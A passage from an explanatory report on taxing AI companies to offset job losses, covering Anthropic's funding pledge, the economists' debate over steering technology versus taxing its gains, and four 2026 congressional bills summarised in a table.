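Anthropic says it is willing to help fund these measures. It committed $350 million, with $200 million for research and policy trials and $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. The total is about 0.5% of a year's sales at the company's current rate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also raised the idea of taxing AI companies to fund a universal income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*.

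Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, questions the timing of OpenAI's list, which the company published while facing stronger competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's motive doesn't make a tax a bad idea, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed taxes that would reduce their own profits. The stronger objection is that neither has promised to pay a comparable amount before a government makes every rival pay too. Anthropic says it is willing to help, but nobody could hold it to that because it names no amount beyond the $350 million.

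Anthropic's thresholds could also be reached too late. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring young people, the national unemployment rate will hardly move, because young workers hold only a small share of jobs. Some may stop looking for work, and official figures then no longer count them as unemployed. Anthropic itself says governments should also watch pay and labour force participation.

### Whether to steer technology or tax it afterwards

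Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to steer companies towards AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. They argue partly that American taxes favour machines. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate is more than 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. At rates of 25% and 5%, a clerk paid $40,000 would cost an employer $50,000, and a system priced at $46,000 would cost $48,300. An employer choosing between them would buy the system, although it costs $6,000 more before tax.

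An extra 5% tax on the system would raise its price by $2,300 and save the clerk's job. The translation agency that saved $175,000 with a $25,000 tool would still buy it, since the same tax adds only $1,250. A low tax on AI therefore mainly prevents automation that saves very little. But it also falls on AI that helps a nurse or a teacher work better, because a token costs the same whatever the customer uses it for. To target the tax more precisely, officials would have to predict which products will replace people, and even developers often don't know.

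Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, argued against a robot tax in 2017. He thought it better to let technology increase output and then use taxes and transfers to help the people it displaced. Jackson and Kanik's tax on engineers supports his argument in principle, because it can fully compensate the workers AI replaces. But this approach is politically weak because transfers need a majority in every budget. The American programme for workers displaced by imports closed to new applicants in 2022 after Congress failed to renew it.

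Other economists worry that early taxes would delay gains that reach poor people as lower prices. If AI eventually cut prices by 2%, someone who spends $30,000 a year would save $600 a year. A tax that delayed the price cut by one month would cost her $50, more than the $37 she would get from a 5% tax on AI sales. The agency example suggests that a low tax would seldom delay the most valuable uses of AI, but a heavy tax on chips or data centres could. Brookings' *Future tax policy* therefore distinguishes taxes on AI services that people consume, which have little effect on investment, from taxes on AI capital, which discourage it.

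Much of this disagreement is about timing. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, two economists whose work Anthropic summarises, favour taxing what people consume, including tokens, as long as people remain the main consumers. They would tax computing power later, if AI systems came to consume much of what the economy produces. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that a robot tax is worth having only until the routine workers who cannot change occupation retire. Growiec and colleagues also expect a token tax to work best at the start. These models support a low tax on AI use now, and heavy taxes on capital only if labour's share of income collapses. Acemoglu would still object that taxing in this order would do little to change which technologies companies build.

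### How far the bills had got

Four proposals by members of Congress were the most detailed by late 2026, and all of them were far from becoming law.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would benefit | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | AI companies, in shares | All residents | Introduced in June |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | Large AI companies | People hired for public jobs | Introduced in August |
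| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | The largest technology companies | Trainees and unemployed people | Introduced in September |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act and data-centre tax (Wyden) | Data-centre operators | Unemployed people, including gig workers | Draft text in October |

*Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Kelly's bill would tax both AI and digital advertising. The advertising tax would raise money even if AI sales disappointed, but it would also tax business that doesn't displace workers. In *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026), the president of the Teamsters union praised the bill for putting workers "at the table". *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News) reports that Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks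 when the jobless rate jumps. It would also create an allowance for jobseekers not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance.

All four sponsors sit with the Democrats. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and it had no official cosponsors in June. President Trump also wants the public to own part of the AI companies. His commerce secretary favours a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, according to Fortune (2026). But Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that, as of June, the administration had no legal mechanism for acquiring the shares. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have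 to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
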